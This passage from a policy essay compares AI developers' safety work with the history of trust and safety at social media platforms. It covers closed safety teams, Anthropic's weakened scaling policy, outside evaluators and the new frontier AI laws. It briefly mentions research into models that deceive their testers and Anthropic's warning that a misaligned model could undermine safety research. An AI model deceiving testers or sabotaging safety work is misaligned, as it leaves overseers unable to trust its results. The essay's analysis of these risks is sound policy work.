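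In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Antonina Vykhrest (2025), who used to work on safety at TikTok, finds the comparison with platforms useful but sees the same difficulty. She notes that social media amplified what users posted, whereas AI systems can generate content, make decisions and act. She thinks the harms seen so far are likely only the earliest, and that the most devastating are usually those nobody anticipated. Platforms also took years to set up a way to share information about terrorist content, and AI developers may not have that long.

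A company can't lose more than it is worth. CBS News quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic accident, and that the whole industry might not be able to either. Other people would bear any damage beyond what the company and its insurers can pay, so a purely commercial calculation leaves it out. Investors have even less reason to put a price on extinction. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, Mowshowitz remarks that the two would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

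### Two kinds of safety spending

These differences affect some safety work much more than the rest. Customers notice when a chatbot insults people or invents facts, but not whether its developer has studied how its models might deceive their testers.

| | Preventing harmful outputs | Research on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Stopping a shop's chatbot from abusing its customers | Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon |
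| Who would notice a decline | Customers, journalists and courts | Mostly the developer's own staff |
| Closest equivalent at a platform | Placement controls and routine moderation | Meta's research into users' bad experiences |
| Durability, going by the platforms | High when customers suffer the failure, lower when strangers do | Low if reputation is the main motive |

Placement controls outlasted the scandals at YouTube and Meta because advertisers kept wanting them. Businesses will likewise keep wanting chatbots that don't embarrass them, so developers' work on preventing such embarrassment should last. Protection for third parties is less secure. For example, xAI restricted Grok's sexualised images after a worldwide outcry, but journalists were still finding such images three months later.

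The precedent is worse for research. Meta's layoffs hit its user researchers especially hard and X cut most of its safety engineers, but neither loss was obvious to the public at the time. If AI developers research severe risks only to protect their reputations, they could cut that research with little risk of a backlash.

But AI researchers have scarce skills, and some took their jobs because they worry about these risks. A developer that neglects safety work may lose them to a rival, and they may publicly explain why they left. Much alignment research also helps make models more capable, which gives developers a commercial reason to continue it. That reason doesn't apply to work that would mainly lead a developer not to release a model.

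David Sullivan, who runs the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, suspects that AI companies make these problems worse by dividing the work. On the podcast with Iyer, he described one group that studies catastrophic risks, another that studies bias and accountability, and a third that does trust and safety. He doesn't think they talk to each other enough. Sullivan also thinks the constant attention to new models distracts from the products people actually use. He is probably right about everyday harms, but a model can be dangerous inside the company before it becomes a product.

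### Safety teams and commitments since 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received the promised computing power.

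In October 2024, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. The company had set up a small Mission Alignment team the month before, and disbanded it in February 2026. Some of the staff moved to other teams, so these closures don't show how much safety work OpenAI stopped doing. Safety work also grew at other companies. Google DeepMind formed a new safety and alignment organisation in early 2024, and Leike went to Anthropic to lead similar research.

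The closures don't fit the pattern of the advertiser boycotts. No large group of customers had pushed OpenAI to create these teams, and the company didn't wait for a scandal to fade before closing them. Leike's complaint points to competition for staff and computing power inside a fast-growing company.

Anthropic weakened its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, while its valuation was rising. The policy sets out what safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, replaced some numerical limits with qualitative ones, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, responded by cutting Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, moving it from "moderate" to "weak". It cut the score again, to 1.7, a year later.

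On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's commitment to pause if its safeguards weren't adequate. Anthropic replaced it with a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The argument is serious, because a pause by one careful company might leave the lead to less careful ones, but any developer could use it to drop any expensive commitment.

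Two days later, Amodei refused to lift the limits on military use. Consumers paid much more attention to that refusal than to the change in policy, although the abandoned promise could have slowed Anthropic's research.

The weaker policy still constrains Anthropic to some extent. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in its 2 November filing that it might "imminently meet" the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, which would trigger extra safety rules. On 10 November it told investors it had met the threshold, a judgment based on what it expected from future models.

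Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models, and not to give in to business or political pressure. YouTube's chief executive made a similarly firm promise in 2017. Anthropic's record is mixed, since it resisted the Pentagon in February but dropped its data retention rule in September after customers objected. Amodei's promise also seems to go further than the prospectus, where Mowshowitz found that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

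### What outsiders can check

Regulators made X disclose how many safety engineers and moderators it employed, so outsiders could measure the cuts. AI developers disclose far less. The Indian Express reports Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 as $8.95 billion, and Mowshowitz's review gives its total headcount, but neither gives the share that went to safety. The best-known figure that any frontier developer has attached to safety is OpenAI's 20%, which was a promise rather than a record of spending.

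Headcount may also become a poor measure. Anthropic's models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", according to a passage Nolan quotes. A small team with more computing power might do more than a large one, although Anthropic warns that a misaligned model could undermine the research it carries out. The share of computing power used for safety would be more informative than the number of researchers.

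In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its post *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

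The access has already led to some criticism. In November METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers can't judge it without seeing the evidence.

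The AI evaluators began work much sooner than the auditors Facebook promised in 2020. But developers still give evaluators access voluntarily, so they could narrow it once the public loses interest.

### What the law requires

Four laws set a legal floor for frontier developers. The table describes their duties for the largest developers or the most capable models.

| Law | Main duties | Timing | Maximum fine |
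|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | |
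| EU AI Act | Test models, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep models secure | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois details come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), which calls SB 315 the first state law to require such audits.

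None of these laws sets a minimum number of safety staff or a minimum share of spending. All of them require reports, so they should protect compliance jobs, much as European law did at the platforms. The EU's duty to test models goes further because companies need people who know how to run the tests. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closest to protecting a budget. Signatories agree to give the people responsible for severe risks adequate staff, money and computing power, but what counts as adequate is open to argument.

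The American laws depend heavily on what each developer promises in its framework. California's SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but lets it change the document if it publishes its reasons. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its pause commitment, which the law had not required. Annual audits in Illinois could make broken promises easier to spot, but a company can also avoid violations by promising less.

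The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The maximum European fine is a more serious threat, since 3% of the $35 billion Anthropic took in during the year to September would be about $1 billion. California's protection for whistleblowers may do more than its fines, because a developer's staff are often the only people who would know that it had stopped research on severe risks.

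Lawsuits also put legal pressure on AI developers that platforms largely escaped. American law generally shields a platform from liability for what its users post, but Carozza and Nossel report that most legal experts expect no such protection for what a chatbot writes. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* reports that a federal judge treated the output of Character.AI's chatbot as a product rather than protected speech, in a case brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself. The company settled in early 2026, so higher courts haven't decided the question. If they agree with the judge, developers will have a lasting financial reason to prevent harmful outputs, even when the press isn't paying attention. Liability will do less to encourage research on severe risks, because damages come only after the harm and are limited to what the company can pay.
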